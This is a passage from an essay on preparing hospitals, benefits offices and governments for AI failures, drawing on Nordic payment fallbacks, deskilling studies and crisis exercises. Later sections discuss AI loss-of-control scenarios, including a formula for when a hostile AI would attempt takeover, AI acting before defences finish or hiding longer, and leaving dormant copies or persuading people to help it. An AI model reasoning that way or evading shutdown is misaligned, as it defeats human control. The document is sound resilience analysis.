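Sweden's scheme for offline card payments started on 1 July 2026, under an agreement described in the Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025). The card networks were to allow at least SEK 2,000 per purchase at the bank's risk, and each new card was to cover a week of a household's essential purchases. Denmark and Finland have chosen differently.

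| | Sweden | Denmark | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Shops selling food, medicine or fuel | Most large grocery chains, and pharmacies | Depends on the shop and the card |
| Contactless and mobile payments | No | Mobile wallets included | Possible, at the shop's risk |
| Duration | Up to 7 days | At least 7 days | About a week, as a rough estimate |

The Danish figures come from Danmarks Nationalbank and the Danish Payments Council's *Status of the card payment contingency measure in Denmark*, and the Finnish figures come from Finance Finland's *On card-based payments during prolonged disruptions* (2025).

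There is some evidence that the Danish fallback works. On 21 May 2026, a network fault at Nets stopped most Danish card payments for several hours. Danmarks Nationalbank's governor, Ulrik Nødgaard, said many grocery customers did not notice because the offline system took over. He did not say how many, and his bank helped launch the system, but few fallbacks have had such a public test.

#### What AI planners can learn from it

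Working without the usual systems can lead to losses, and someone has to agree in advance to accept them. An offline payment terminal can't check whether the customer has money, so the Swedish agreement puts the risk on the bank and caps it. A benefits office could similarly let officers make provisional payments up to a fixed amount without the usual checks. Without such a rule, a cautious officer would probably wait for the system to return.

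The fallback also has to start when it is needed. Swedish shops must set their terminals to try for online approval first, and the chip takes over only when the connection fails. If a bank's AI fraud screening wrongly refuses valid cards, the terminal is still connected, so the chip doesn't take over. This is an inference from the design, but a fallback that works well in an outage could be useless against widespread errors. Someone would need the authority to switch terminals to offline mode deliberately, and would have to accept more fraud while they stayed offline.

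People can lose the ability to use a fallback. Finance Finland reports that up to 78 percent of payments at Finnish terminals are contactless, and a customer who always pays by phone may not remember a PIN. The Riksbank is therefore right to tell people, in *Offline card payments* (2026), to keep their cards and PINs at hand. It is also studying an offline version of the mobile payment service Swish, according to its *Payments Report 2026* (2026).

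A week of offline card payments would cover only half of a fourteen-day failure. Once a card's chip reaches its offline limit, only an online approval can reset it, and Finance Finland notes that nobody can raise the limit while the card is offline. People would then need cash or bank transfers. The Bank of Finland's *Securing daily payments* explains that Finland also has an emergency account system, which could provide accounts and card services if a single bank had a long disruption.

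Restarting is itself a risk. B.T.'s *Netværksfejl førte til omfattende nedbrud hos Nets* (2026) reports that when Nets restored its connection in May, the backlog of payments overloaded the network, and the company had to restart the whole payment system. An office whose AI system comes back after two weeks should feed in its stored cases gradually.

Finance Finland, which represents the firms that a law would bind, uses the payment work to argue for leaving preparedness to the market, saying that laws are slow to change and reach only some of the companies involved. The Swedish agreement was voluntary, but the Riksbank had a legal responsibility for payments in a crisis, brought the parties together and set a date and minimum amounts. The agreement is therefore better evidence for combining voluntary action with a responsible public authority than for relying on the market alone.

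### Evidence that skills fade

The study most often mentioned in this debate, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find polyps. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

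The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before they had worked with AI and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points is about a fifth of the original rate. The margin of error runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

The study can't prove that AI caused the drop, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, and the patients differed between the two periods. The doctors also did more colonoscopies in the second period, so they may have been tired or rushed. The study also didn't run long enough to show whether the decline continues, or whether a few weeks of practice would reverse it.

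Aviation is a useful comparison because pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If office work is similar, officers may forget how to judge a difficult claim even though they remember how to fill in the form.

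New staff may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library, some of them with an AI assistant. Those who had the assistant averaged 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. The experiment was short and covered only one task, but it assigned people at random. The result suggests that a list of trained staff should record who has done the work without AI, rather than who has worked in the office longest.

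None of these studies measured how fast officials decide benefit claims by hand after years of using AI, but an office can find out by timing its own officials.

### How a backlog grows

In this invented example, a national benefits office works seven days a week and receives 10,000 cases a day. Its 100 officers decide them all with an AI system's help. By hand, each officer can decide 25 cases a day, so the office can decide 2,500.

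- Without the AI system, the backlog grows by 7,500 cases a day.
- After 14 days, 105,000 cases are waiting.
- Once the system is back, overtime raises capacity to 12,000 a day, so the backlog shrinks by 2,000 a day.
- Clearing it takes 52.5 days.

Matching the normal rate by hand would take 300 extra officers, which is not feasible at short notice. But if only 4,000 cases a day concern people who need the money soon, the gap is 1,500 cases a day, which 60 extra officers could close.

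Without the extra staff, 21,000 urgent cases would be waiting after two weeks, even if the officers worked only on urgent cases. By then, the officers would be deciding cases about five days old. The office needs the 60 extra people if waiting five days for a decision does serious harm, but it could manage without them if the harm starts only after ten days.

#### What the simple sum leaves out

Officers would also have to separate the urgent cases from the rest, which the AI system may normally do. At one minute per case, sorting 10,000 cases would occupy about 22 officers all day. The remaining 78 could decide only 1,950 cases, and the office would need 82 extra staff rather than 60. A question on the application form, such as whether the applicant has any other income this month, would do some of the sorting without taking up officers' time.

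The rate of 25 a day may also be optimistic. If it fell by a fifth, the same proportion as in the Polish study, each officer would decide 20 a day, and the office would then need 100 extra people. The Polish researchers measured missed growths rather than speed, so this calculation is a test of the plan, not a forecast.

Simple software could more than offset either correction. If 60 percent of the urgent cases are renewals, a simple program that runs without the AI provider could repeat last month's payment for those. That would leave 1,600 urgent cases a day, which the 100 officers could handle on their own.

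### Idle capacity or slower adoption

Deciding every case by hand would take 400 officers, so the AI system saves the office 300 posts, or €15 million a year at €50,000 each. A finance ministry will reasonably ask why it should spend any of these savings on preparing for a failure that may never happen.

The office could keep 160 officers instead of 100. On a normal day, 80 would decide 2,000 cases by hand while the other 80 decided 8,000 with AI. In a failure, all 160 could decide the 4,000 urgent cases by hand each day. The 60 extra officers cost €3 million a year. If a two-week failure happens once in ten years, the office pays €30 million to keep 21,000 urgent cases from waiting. That is about €1,400 per case, which is a lot to spend to prevent most payment delays.

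A reserve list like the municipality's is much cheaper. If one person in four can again come when called, the office needs 240 names to get 60 people. Four practice days a year at €250 a day would cost €240,000 annually. Including wages during the failure, the list would cost about €124 per urgent case. But in a national failure, every other office could call the same people on the same morning.

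The list also doesn't reveal wrong results. To detect them, the office could have eight officers decide 200 randomly chosen cases by hand each day. If they rejected 10 percent and the AI system rejected 15 percent, a manager would have good reason to investigate, and would know after a few more days whether the difference was real. The office would need six more officers to make up for the slower work, which would cost €300,000 a year. If all officers took turns, each would work by hand about every 13 days, which would also keep their skills in use.

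The list and the daily hand work would cost €540,000 a year, less than 4 percent of what the AI system saves. Postponing the system for six months would cost €7.5 million in lost savings, enough to pay for both for almost 14 years, and claimants would wait longer for any improvement in service. For an office like this one, building a fallback is therefore a better option than slowing adoption.

Once 300 experienced officers have left, the office can't get them back in a fortnight, and there may be nobody left to write the manual instructions. It would therefore be sensible to introduce the AI system first and cut the posts only after the remaining staff and people on the reserve list have handled a full day's urgent cases without it.

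Slower adoption makes more sense where serious harm would begin before any fallback could start, as with medicine ordering in the ranking example. Extra staff who start at hour six cannot help a patient who needed a drug at hour two, so the hospital should have a faster fallback in place before it lets an AI system take over ordering.

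## Testing the plan through exercises

A hospital can write a procedure for ordering medicine by telephone and train staff to use it, but it won't know how long the switch takes until they try it. This is partly why the Finnish Government puts joint exercises at the centre of preparedness. Exercises reveal missing staff, equipment and information, and show whether people can carry out the plan. They also let people who will have to cooperate in a crisis get to know and trust each other. The best-documented AI exercises so far have been discussions, which help find gaps but can't show that a fallback works.

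### How the Nordic countries practise

Finland starts by training its leaders. Its National Defence Courses bring together senior people from politics, public administration, business and other fields to learn how the country would cope in a crisis. Regional authorities run similar courses for local officials, companies and organisations.

Joint exercises then give people practice in working together. Technology Industries of Finland's *TIETO26 Exercise* describes TIETO, which takes place every other year, as the country's largest joint exercise for companies and authorities. According to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *TIETO24 exercise develops society’s preparedness for hybrid threats*, more than 180 organisations signed up in 2024 and, after several training days, spent three days role-playing a large disruption to the energy sector. The 2026 exercise was about food supply.

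The agency reports in *Working together as a society made an impression* (2024) that a NATO delegation visiting TIETO24 was impressed by the trust between companies and authorities. This is fair evidence that the exercise builds relationships, but the delegation saw only a small part of it, and its praise doesn't show how quickly anyone could have restored the power.

The National Emergency Supply Agency took a more demanding approach in a project on wind power. Testers tried to break into the premises and systems of three volunteer companies, and the results became the basis for exercise scenarios. An AI exercise could likewise start from a weakness found in a real system.

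#### Sweden's national exercises

Total Defence Exercise 2020 was Sweden's first national total defence exercise in more than 30 years. It had just over 400 participants, including authorities, municipalities and companies, according to the Swedish Armed Forces and MSB's *Totalförsvarsövning 2020*. The scenario escalated from cyberattacks through terrorism to war.

RUSI's *Northern Composure* reports the organisers' first lessons. They found it far harder than they had expected to get clear messages to the public during a sustained disinformation campaign. They also found it complicated to manage the point at which the armed forces stop supporting civilian authorities and start needing support from them. The government responded to the first problem by deciding to create the Psychological Defence Agency. RUSI's account, written before the exercise had finished, doesn't include the repeat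 test needed to show whether the messages now reach people.

The pandemic interrupted the exercise, and the organisers postponed the main field part. Participants found that the contacts they had made helped them respond to the real crisis.

Sweden is now running a new series, described in MCF's *Aktuella övningar 2027–2030* (2026).

| Date | Main subject |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Organising staff for war |
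| June 2026 | Receiving civilian and humanitarian help from abroad |
| From autumn 2026, in two parts | Keeping total defence supplied with information |
| March 2027 | Setting priorities during an armed attack |

In the Municipality of Boden, the first exercise was a seminar on how leadership and priorities would change in war (Municipality of Boden, 2026). The exercises on information and priorities are closer than the others to what an AI failure would demand, so the organisers of a future series could add the loss of an AI service to either one without creating a separate national exercise. MCF plans a final evaluation of all four subjects, which will go to whoever commissioned the project. Each municipality will still have to correct its own faults.

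Companies often have only a small part in Swedish exercises. Charlotte Petri Gornitzka, the government's national adviser on cooperation with business in total defence, tried to reverse this with a residential course in April 2026. Her report, *Merkurius* (2026), describes how senior people from 14 companies and ten authorities worked through a crisis that grew into war, including a cyberattack on food warehouses. They also staged a television debate on whether the state should start rationing and commandeering property.

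Participants gave the course average scores of 4.2 to 4.7 out of 5 on four questions about its value. They found it useful, but the scores don't measure whether their organisations would perform better. Petri Gornitzka concludes that exercises usually start from problems as the authorities see them, and so miss problems and solutions that companies could point out. She sees Finland, where much of the business leadership takes longer total defence courses, as the example to follow.

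#### Norway's Total Defence Year

Norway made 2026 its Total Defence Year. Aarsæther and Gjerde (2026) argue in *Hvorfor skal kommunene øve på krig?* that the armed forces are used to practising for war and that the rest of the country should now practise too.

On 12 March, civilian and military health services practised for war at three locations, including Narvik and Tromsø, and in a digital simulation, according to the Norwegian Armed Forces' *Arctic Health preparedness*. Volunteers played the casualties. Norway's civil defence service planned a May exercise in which about 400 people would practise protecting civilians in the north, according to High North News' *The Norwegian Civil Defence to Practice War Scenario in the North* (2026).

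Critical Communications Review (2026) reports that experience from the year will help shape the design of Norway's next emergency communications network. Linking an exercise to a planned purchase is sensible because the people who found a fault can then influence what the state buys.

### Exercises about AI emergencies

RAND has run the largest documented series of AI crisis exercises. According to Girven, who works on the project, its staff ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year. Each exercise lasts two hours and players don't need to prepare, so it is easy to repeat but leaves little time for detail.

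*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, in which participants played senior US officials advising the president. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, robots and infrastructure controls, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

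The players' preferred responses depended on the cause. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, but wanted China's help against a rogue AI system. They thought it would be very hard to prepare for both at once. But they found some measures that made sense whatever the cause, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

All four groups wanted to shut down the affected systems, but they doubted that the government could do so selectively. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first or what the side effects would be. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. Two groups discussed what the public should do, and their members disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines.

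RAND worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila on exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an AI model the government had backed, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against its developer would have meant admitting a failure and harming a company the state had paid to build up.

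Halfway through the exercise, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download. The government then lost most of the influence it had gained by dealing with a single developer. The officials couldn't independently assess either model and didn't know how exposed their infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They found it more useful to give specific advice to the organisations most at risk than to issue a broad public warning.

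Other exercises have covered narrower problems. In January 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, brought together public safety officials and AI experts to discuss how AI could disrupt emergency services (*Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response*, 2025). In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference.

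#### What a discussion can prove

A discussion among experts is good evidence of what they don't know. If former senior officials can't say who would shut down a fleet of robots, either no procedure exists or the people who might need it haven't heard of it.

Players' actions in an exercise are also better evidence than their recommendations. In the European exercises, for example, officials spent time arguing about what kind of event they were facing, which delayed their response. Ministers might behave differently in a real emergency, with lives at stake.

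The recommendations warrant more caution. All four American groups discussed who was behind the attack, and players in each wanted better ways of finding out. But the scenario did not reveal this, so they were almost bound to ask. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations rather than current or former officials. RAND's own staff also wrote the scenario, took the notes and decided which issues had mattered most. The four runs are therefore not independent confirmations of the recommendations, and they provide no evidence of how likely such an attack is.

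Exercises would test the plan better if they compared groups playing under different conditions. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues for using experimental wargames to gather evidence about behaviour. For example, organisers could randomly give half of twenty groups a written threshold for declaring an emergency, then compare how long each group took to act. Smith and colleagues may run a similar test, giving future players the means to identify an attacker quickly to see whether it helps, but they do not mention random assignment.

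### An AI exercise in three stages

The following programme is a proposal for a hospital, municipality or similar organisation. It starts with a discussion because timing a fallback is of little use if nobody knows who is allowed to start it.

#### A discussion of who decides

The discussion takes about three hours and uses one of the planning cases. Before anyone speaks, each participant writes down who can order staff to stop using the AI system. This takes five minutes, and if ten people name four different officials, the organiser has found a serious fault.

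The organiser then releases information in the order staff would receive it. At 6:40 the provider stops responding. At 9:00 a carer reports a missed insulin visit. At noon the provider says the service is safe to use again but offers no evidence. After each message, the group must agree on an action, who will order it and that person's telephone number. Any action without a named person goes on the list of faults.

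#### A switch-off test

Next, the organisation disconnects one AI service for a set time, such as four hours. If a delay could hurt someone, a test team should first work without the service on copies of real cases while a second team handles the same cases normally. Comparing the two teams' results shows how many mistakes the test team made.

This arrangement is safe, but it can miss hidden dependencies. For example, if the telephone directory uses the same AI provider, it will keep working because the provider is still connected. Once the test team has met its targets, the organisation should therefore disconnect the service for everyone, starting with one ward or office at a quiet time.

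Staff should also take the separate test for wrong results, which plants mistakes in a copy of the system's output. This test can include AI agents that act on their own. Scopelliti's *What Happens When AI Becomes Part of the Crisis?* describes an agent that mistakenly isolates a healthy computer system. A second agent detects the outage and redirects traffic, and a third treats the redirected traffic as a new problem. Staff therefore need to practise noticing the error, cutting off the agent's access and working out what it did.

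#### A combined exercise

The last stage takes a full day and involves the organisation's own staff, the provider, neighbouring organisations and a broadcaster. The AI service fails, and there is evidence for both a technical fault and an attack. Managers then hear a cloned voice falsely saying that the service is working again. The service does return in the afternoon, but some of its results are wrong.

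Some genuine messages should look suspicious too. If four of ten messages are false, a team that rejects all ten avoids every deception but ignores six genuine messages, one of which may be about a patient. The organiser should therefore count both the false messages a team accepts and the genuine ones it rejects.

Players shouldn't learn the cause of the failure until the exercise ends. The exercise should test whether they can protect urgent work without knowing the cause and avoid steps that would be harmful if their first guess were wrong.

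#### What to measure

| Measure | Discussion | Switch-off test | Combined exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the first clue to the first question about wrong results | From the failure to the first report | The same, without warning of what will fail |
| Time to decide | From the first report to a named person's order | The same | The same, while the cause is disputed |
| Time until the fallback works | An estimate to check later | From the failure to the first urgent task done correctly | The same, with a key person absent |
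| Share of urgent work done | An estimate to check later | Urgent tasks finished, divided by those due | The same, for all the organisations together |
| Errors | Wrong beliefs about powers or contacts | Wrong results per 100 tasks | Also false messages believed and genuine ones rejected |

The organiser should set a target for each measure before the exercise. Otherwise, people will be tempted to decide afterwards that whatever happened was good enough.

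### A worked result

A hypothetical hospital's plan says that staff can order medicine by telephone within 90 minutes of losing the AI ordering system. Serious harm would begin after two hours without it. To test the plan, one team works without the system from 8:00 until noon, when 40 urgent orders are due, while a second team makes sure patients get their medicine.

| Event | Time | Minutes since the failure |
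|---|---|---|
| The organiser disconnects the test team | 8:00 | 0 |
| Staff report the failure | 8:10 | 10 |
| A manager orders the switch to telephones | 9:20 | 80 |
| Staff complete the first correct order | 10:20 | 140 |

The fallback started 20 minutes after serious harm would have begun. By noon the team had completed 28 of the 40 orders, and two of those 28 contained a wrong dose.

Half the delay came from waiting for a decision, which would cost little to fix. Without the separate times, the hospital might have concluded that it needed more staff or a larger stock of medicine. A new rule could let the duty pharmacist switch to telephones 15 minutes after a failure without asking anyone. If the other steps took as long as before, the fallback would work after 75 minutes, with 45 minutes to spare. At the same speed, the team could then handle about 46 orders by noon, which is more than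 enough.

The rule would not prevent wrong doses. The hospital could have a colleague read each order back, but if that slowed the work by a quarter, the team would complete only about 34 orders. If two people had been taking orders, adding a third would raise the number to about 51. The revised plan therefore needs the 15-minute rule, the read-back and one more person on the phones.

Until the hospital repeats the test, it should record its fallback time as 140 minutes, because the 75-minute figure is only a calculation. The repeat should involve a different shift, preferably at night, because the morning team may have been unusually good or bad. The two errors in 28 orders could also have been bad luck.

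### How exercises go wrong

#### Scripted success

Someone from outside the office should choose the shift and hour of the test, because an organiser who wants a good result can pick a well-staffed day and tell everyone the date. The test should also last long enough for a backlog to form, rather than stop as soon as the fallback starts.

Publicity encourages the same fault. *Praiseworthy performance by security authorities in national cyber exercise* (2024), from Finland's Ministry of Transport and Communications, reported praise from a government coordination group that had itself taken part in the 2024 exercise. The authorities may have good reasons to keep weaknesses secret, but an independent reviewer should still see those weaknesses.

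#### Absent suppliers

The companies on the Merkurius course included a telecoms operator, a bank and a drug company, but none whose main business was AI or cloud computing. In the European AI exercises, officials played the cabinet, so the organisers scripted the developer's behaviour. A real provider might refuse to share information, or it might offer a solution that nobody in the room had considered.

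Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies are making their own plans for the "day after" a disaster, including the risk of a public revolt. Such plans are less useful to a hospital than a provider that practises answering its emergency line. Contracts could require the provider to take part in one exercise a year. If the provider refuses, the hospital should plan on getting no help from it.

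#### Lessons nobody acts on

Evaluation reports often end with recommendations that no one in particular is responsible for carrying out. Each fault needs an owner, a deadline and a repeat test, and it should stay on the list until the organisation passes that test. If an exercise finds 20 faults and managers mark 15 as fixed, but staff have retested only six, the organisation can be confident about only six repairs. Finland's annual security report to the government could include such figures for vital functions.

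#### Harm from the test itself

A live test can cause the kind of disruption it is meant to prevent. One person who isn't taking part should have the authority to stop it and a written limit for when to do so, such as one urgent order running more than 30 minutes late. Staff should practise reconnecting the service beforehand, because a restart can go wrong, as it did at Nets. The organiser should tell emergency services about the test but keep its time secret from outsiders, because an attacker could exploit the test.

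False messages need similar care. If a practice message about cancelled pensions reached the public, people might believe it and then doubt the next genuine warning. Players should receive such messages only on closed channels, and each one should be labelled as part of an exercise in case anyone else sees it.

Planners can practise only parts of the response to a loss of control, because nobody should release an uncontrolled AI agent to test whether a country can stop it. They can, for example, practise isolating a server, revoking an agent's passwords or reaching the right minister at night.

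## Where the Nordic model does not fit AI

Exercises can show whether a hospital's fallback works, but not whether planners were right to borrow from a system designed for war. Paasonen and Widlund explain that Finland shaped its preparedness around its closeness to Russia and later extended it to non-military threats. An AI failure may have no attacker, spread worldwide in minutes, build up over years or leave nothing to recover.

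### Failures nobody can deter

Nordic governments prepare partly to deter attacks. If an enemy expects Sweden's hospitals and railways to keep working under fire, it has less to gain from attacking them. Lord Harris of Haringey, who chairs Britain's National Preparedness Commission, called resilience a vital component of "defence by denial" in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025).

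Deterrence works only on someone who is considering an attack, can see the defender's preparations and might change their mind. A foreign government meets those conditions, so deterrence still makes sense against states that would use AI to attack, but it cannot prevent a faulty update.

Swedish doctrine has already moved some way from assuming that the attacker is known. *The military-strategic rationality of hybrid warfare* (Ljungkvist, 2024) examines how Sweden has rebuilt total defence around hybrid attacks, which may leave it unclear whether a state or a criminal gang is responsible, or whether the event is crime, terrorism or war. Swedish authorities therefore have reason to protect services before they know who disrupted them, as they would also need to do in an AI failure. But they still expect a hostile actor, so officials may look for a saboteur first and be slow to check whether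 a change by the supplier caused the disruption.

A hostile AI system is a harder case. Gruetzemacher argues that resilience would deter one, because a system planning to take control would be less sure of succeeding. Nobody has tested this. A simple formula, which is not his, shows what the argument assumes:

*Attempt a takeover if q × G > (1 − q) × L*

- *q* is the chance that the attempt succeeds.
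- *G* is what the system gains by succeeding.
- *L* is what it loses by failing.

If *G* is 100 and *L* is 10, an attempt is worthwhile whenever *q* is above about 9 percent. Preparations that cut *q*, the chance of success, from 60 to 20 percent would not deter the system, because *L* would then have to be at least 25. A system that expects its developer to replace it next month may have almost nothing to lose. It might also react to better defences by acting before the country finishes them, or by hiding for longer.

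Preparedness that cut the chance of a takeover from 60 to 20 percent would be an enormous gain even if it deterred no AI system from trying. Governments can therefore justify spending on it without assuming anything about how an AI system would reason.

Preparedness for AI failures also lacks the motive that a hostile neighbour provides. Brigadier General Eero Rebo, Estonia's defence attaché in London, told the joint committee that an aggressive neighbour had led his country to prepare its citizens and local communities as well as its army. His Finnish counterpart, Captain Juha Ravanti, said more Finns had volunteered for the military academy since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

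Frightening people is a poor way to get them to prepare. In Parallel Parliament's *Civil Preparedness for War Debate* (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Farmer argued that people give up deep-rooted assumptions only when they fear for their survival, but that fear-based campaigns lead to panic and blame. Lord Harris would start with practical advice about ordinary emergencies, such as a power cut after a flood. For AI, that could mean telling people what to do if their bank card stops working, which doesn't require them to have an opinion about superintelligence.

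### Minutes instead of weeks

Nordic war plans allow for surprise, but parts of them depend on a build-up period in which conscripts report for duty, factories change what they make and less affected regions send help. Software can fail before even one manager can decide how to respond. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of computers in less time than the hospital in the worked exercise took to order the switch to telephones. Gruetzemacher thinks some losses of control could happen too fast for people to decide on a response at all.

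Harm often spreads more slowly than the failure that causes it. An outage may reach 190 municipalities within a minute, but their home-care lists last until the next day. The Nordic practice of leaving each task with the people who normally do it helps, because a nurse with a paper list can keep working without waiting for a minister's decision. Local fallbacks therefore work well in fast failures, but measures that need a national decision work poorly unless the government has delegated the decision or set up an automatic cut-off beforehand.

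Borders are a bigger problem because an army can defend a coastline, but an uncontrolled AI system could run on servers in twenty countries. Gruetzemacher points out that stopping it would require those countries to coordinate, or one of them to act on another's territory without permission. Finland could realistically attempt only coordination.

The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also concludes that coalitions are usually better placed to address AI risks than single companies or countries (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It estimates that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, depending on the capability. Once a developer has released such a model, no government can recall every copy. A Nordic cut-off could still disconnect Nordic hospitals from a dangerous service, but that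 is a much smaller aim than stopping the model.

Neighbours can help each other only if they don't all lose the same service. Suppose each AI provider has a 5 percent chance of a long failure in a given year. If Finland and Sweden use the same provider, there is a 5 percent chance that both lose service that year. If they use different providers that fail independently, that chance falls to 0.25 percent, but the chance that at least one country loses service rises to almost 10 percent. Using different providers is probably still better, because a country that lost service would nearly always have a neighbour able to send staff and lend computing power.

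### Dependence with no starting date

Emergency powers begin with an event and should end when it is over. Growing dependence on AI may never produce an event that a duty officer could report. Gruetzemacher still counts it as a form of accidental loss of control if people can eventually no longer agree to switch the systems off.

Finland's experience with climate change, another slow threat, is a warning. Paasonen and Widlund cite a 2021 study for the Finnish government which found that comprehensive security offered a ready-made and very useful framework for climate threats, but officials had not fully brought climate change into it.

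Road safety, which improved without needing any one crisis, is a more hopeful precedent. The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes how road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Carmakers added seat belts, crumple zones and airbags, while governments enforced speed limits and attitudes to drink-driving changed.

But road deaths are easy to count, whereas there is no comparable figure for office staff slowly forgetting how to decide claims by hand. Road safety also improved after decades of rising deaths, and the essay concedes that the pace of AI's spread makes adaptation harder.

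Planners can create the missing event themselves. Suppose a hospital pharmacy can switch to telephone orders in 90 minutes, and patients come to serious harm after 120. If staff become 10 percent slower each year, the switch takes 99 minutes after one year, 109 after two, just under 120 after three and 132 after four. By then it is too slow, although no single year's increase looked alarming. An annual timed test would show the trend. A rule could also forbid the hospital to give AI any new tasks once the switch takes more than 100 minutes, as it would after two years.

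Somebody has to enforce such a rule when ministers are busy. Lord Harris told the joint committee that immediate political needs displace work on crises that haven't happened yet. He pointed to the independent committee that Britain's Climate Change Act created to report on the government's progress. The government preferred to convene temporary groups of experts on individual topics, perhaps twelve over three years. A temporary group could describe a country's dependence on AI in one year, but a standing body would be much better at noticing large increases in that dependence over time.

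### Outcomes that allow no recovery

Nordic planners assume that the country will survive and be able to recover. Gruetzemacher separates cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible, and accepts that no response plan can help in the latter.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard human extinction as the main danger from advanced AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that humanity would get no second attempt. If they are right, a six-month grain reserve would not help, because nobody would survive to use it. They call for an international halt to developing such systems.

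Even a small chance of an unrecoverable failure can make prevention the priority. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30 percent chance of a recoverable failure that does 100 units of harm and a 2 percent chance of an unrecoverable one that does 100,000.

- The expected harm is 30 units from recoverable failures and 2,000 from unrecoverable ones.
- Fallbacks that halved the harm from recoverable failures would save 15 units.
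- Prevention that lowered the 2 percent chance to 1.98 percent would save 20.

The calculation is less useful to a municipality, which can buy radios and print lists but cannot reduce the chance of a superintelligent takeover. It also assumes that prevention and resilience compete for the same money, whereas defenders of resilience see it as an extra layer of protection. Bengio, Kankanhalli and their co-authors made societal resilience a separate pillar of their research priorities because growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents showed that prevention alone was insufficient. Those incidents were recoverable, though, so they support preparing for smaller failures but are little evidence about the worst ones.

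Gruetzemacher does have a reply for the worst cases. He wants engineers to make some of them recoverable with limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around. For example, people could keep physical switches for shutting down energy infrastructure, and robots could obey only commands that carry a cryptographic authorisation checked by their hardware.

The cryptographic part could prove weaker than it looks. Engineers relied for years on the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, which help to verify that data is genuine, before researchers found practical ways to defeat them. A physical switch needs no cryptography, but engineers should be wary of calling a mathematical barrier absolute when its strength depends partly on nobody having found a way to break it. Containing a system might not end the danger either. Gruetzemacher expects that it could leave dormant copies on other devices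 or persuade people to help it.

The case for prevention therefore gives governments good reason not to rely on resilience, but little reason to go without it. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view can support both a halt and paper lists in hospitals, especially since a government can order a shutdown more easily when essential services have fallbacks. It should not count the lists or the grain as protection against extinction.

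### Whether preparedness excuses careless developers

Fallbacks could make AI companies less careful. If hospitals can manage without a model, its failure does less damage, and the developer faces smaller claims and less public anger. This concern is realistic, since Bengio and colleagues judge in the Singapore Consensus that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them.

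Whether preparedness weakens those incentives depends on who pays for the response. Suppose a safety test costs a developer €10 million and cuts the chance of a serious failure from 5 percent to 1 percent. With fallbacks in place, a failure would cost customers only €100 million, but public bodies would spend another €200 million on manual work.

| The developer must pay for | Expected saving from the test | Does the test pay for itself? |
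|---|---|---|
| Customers' losses only | 4% × €100 million = €4 million | No |
| Customers' losses and the manual work | 4% × €300 million = €12 million | Yes |

A law that let hospitals and municipalities recover the cost of running their fallbacks from the developer would therefore remove much of the problem. It would work less well against a small developer that could go bankrupt, or one that had released its model for anyone to download and had no contract with the users.

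Dependence on an AI model can also protect a careless provider. A hospital that cannot work without the model can hardly threaten to cancel the contract, and a government will hesitate to punish a company that much of the country relies on. Fallbacks make threats of cancellation or punishment more believable.

### Small countries with high trust

Britain has tried to copy parts of the Nordic model, so it is a useful test of whether the model could work elsewhere. In *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee judged the UK underprepared and its government apparently complacent. Most plans dealt with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, rather than several that triggered one another. Dozens of committees and strategies had "resilience" in their names, but most weren't connected to the others, and businesses were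 only marginally involved. An AI failure that disrupted payments, care and food deliveries together would expose all these weaknesses.

The committee wants a national course for senior leaders, modelled on Finland's, and a cabinet minister solely responsible for resilience. The course would be easier to copy than the culture around it. Ravanti told the joint committee that "you cannot forge culture", and that Finland had run more than 250 of its three-and-a-half-week courses since roughly the 1950s, or three to four a year. Britain has about twelve times as many people, so it would need around 40 courses a year to reach the same share of the population. That is affordable, but thousands of British graduates would be much less likely to know each other personally. In Finland, a banker might later phone a civil servant from the same course.

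A country's size also matters less in some industries than its population suggests. According to the National Resilience Committee, nine retailers account for about 94.5 percent of the food sold through British supermarkets. A minister could bring their managers together and ask which AI systems they rely on. Local charities would be far harder to reach because, as Lord Harris said in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026), they have no single point of contact.

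#### What trust contributes

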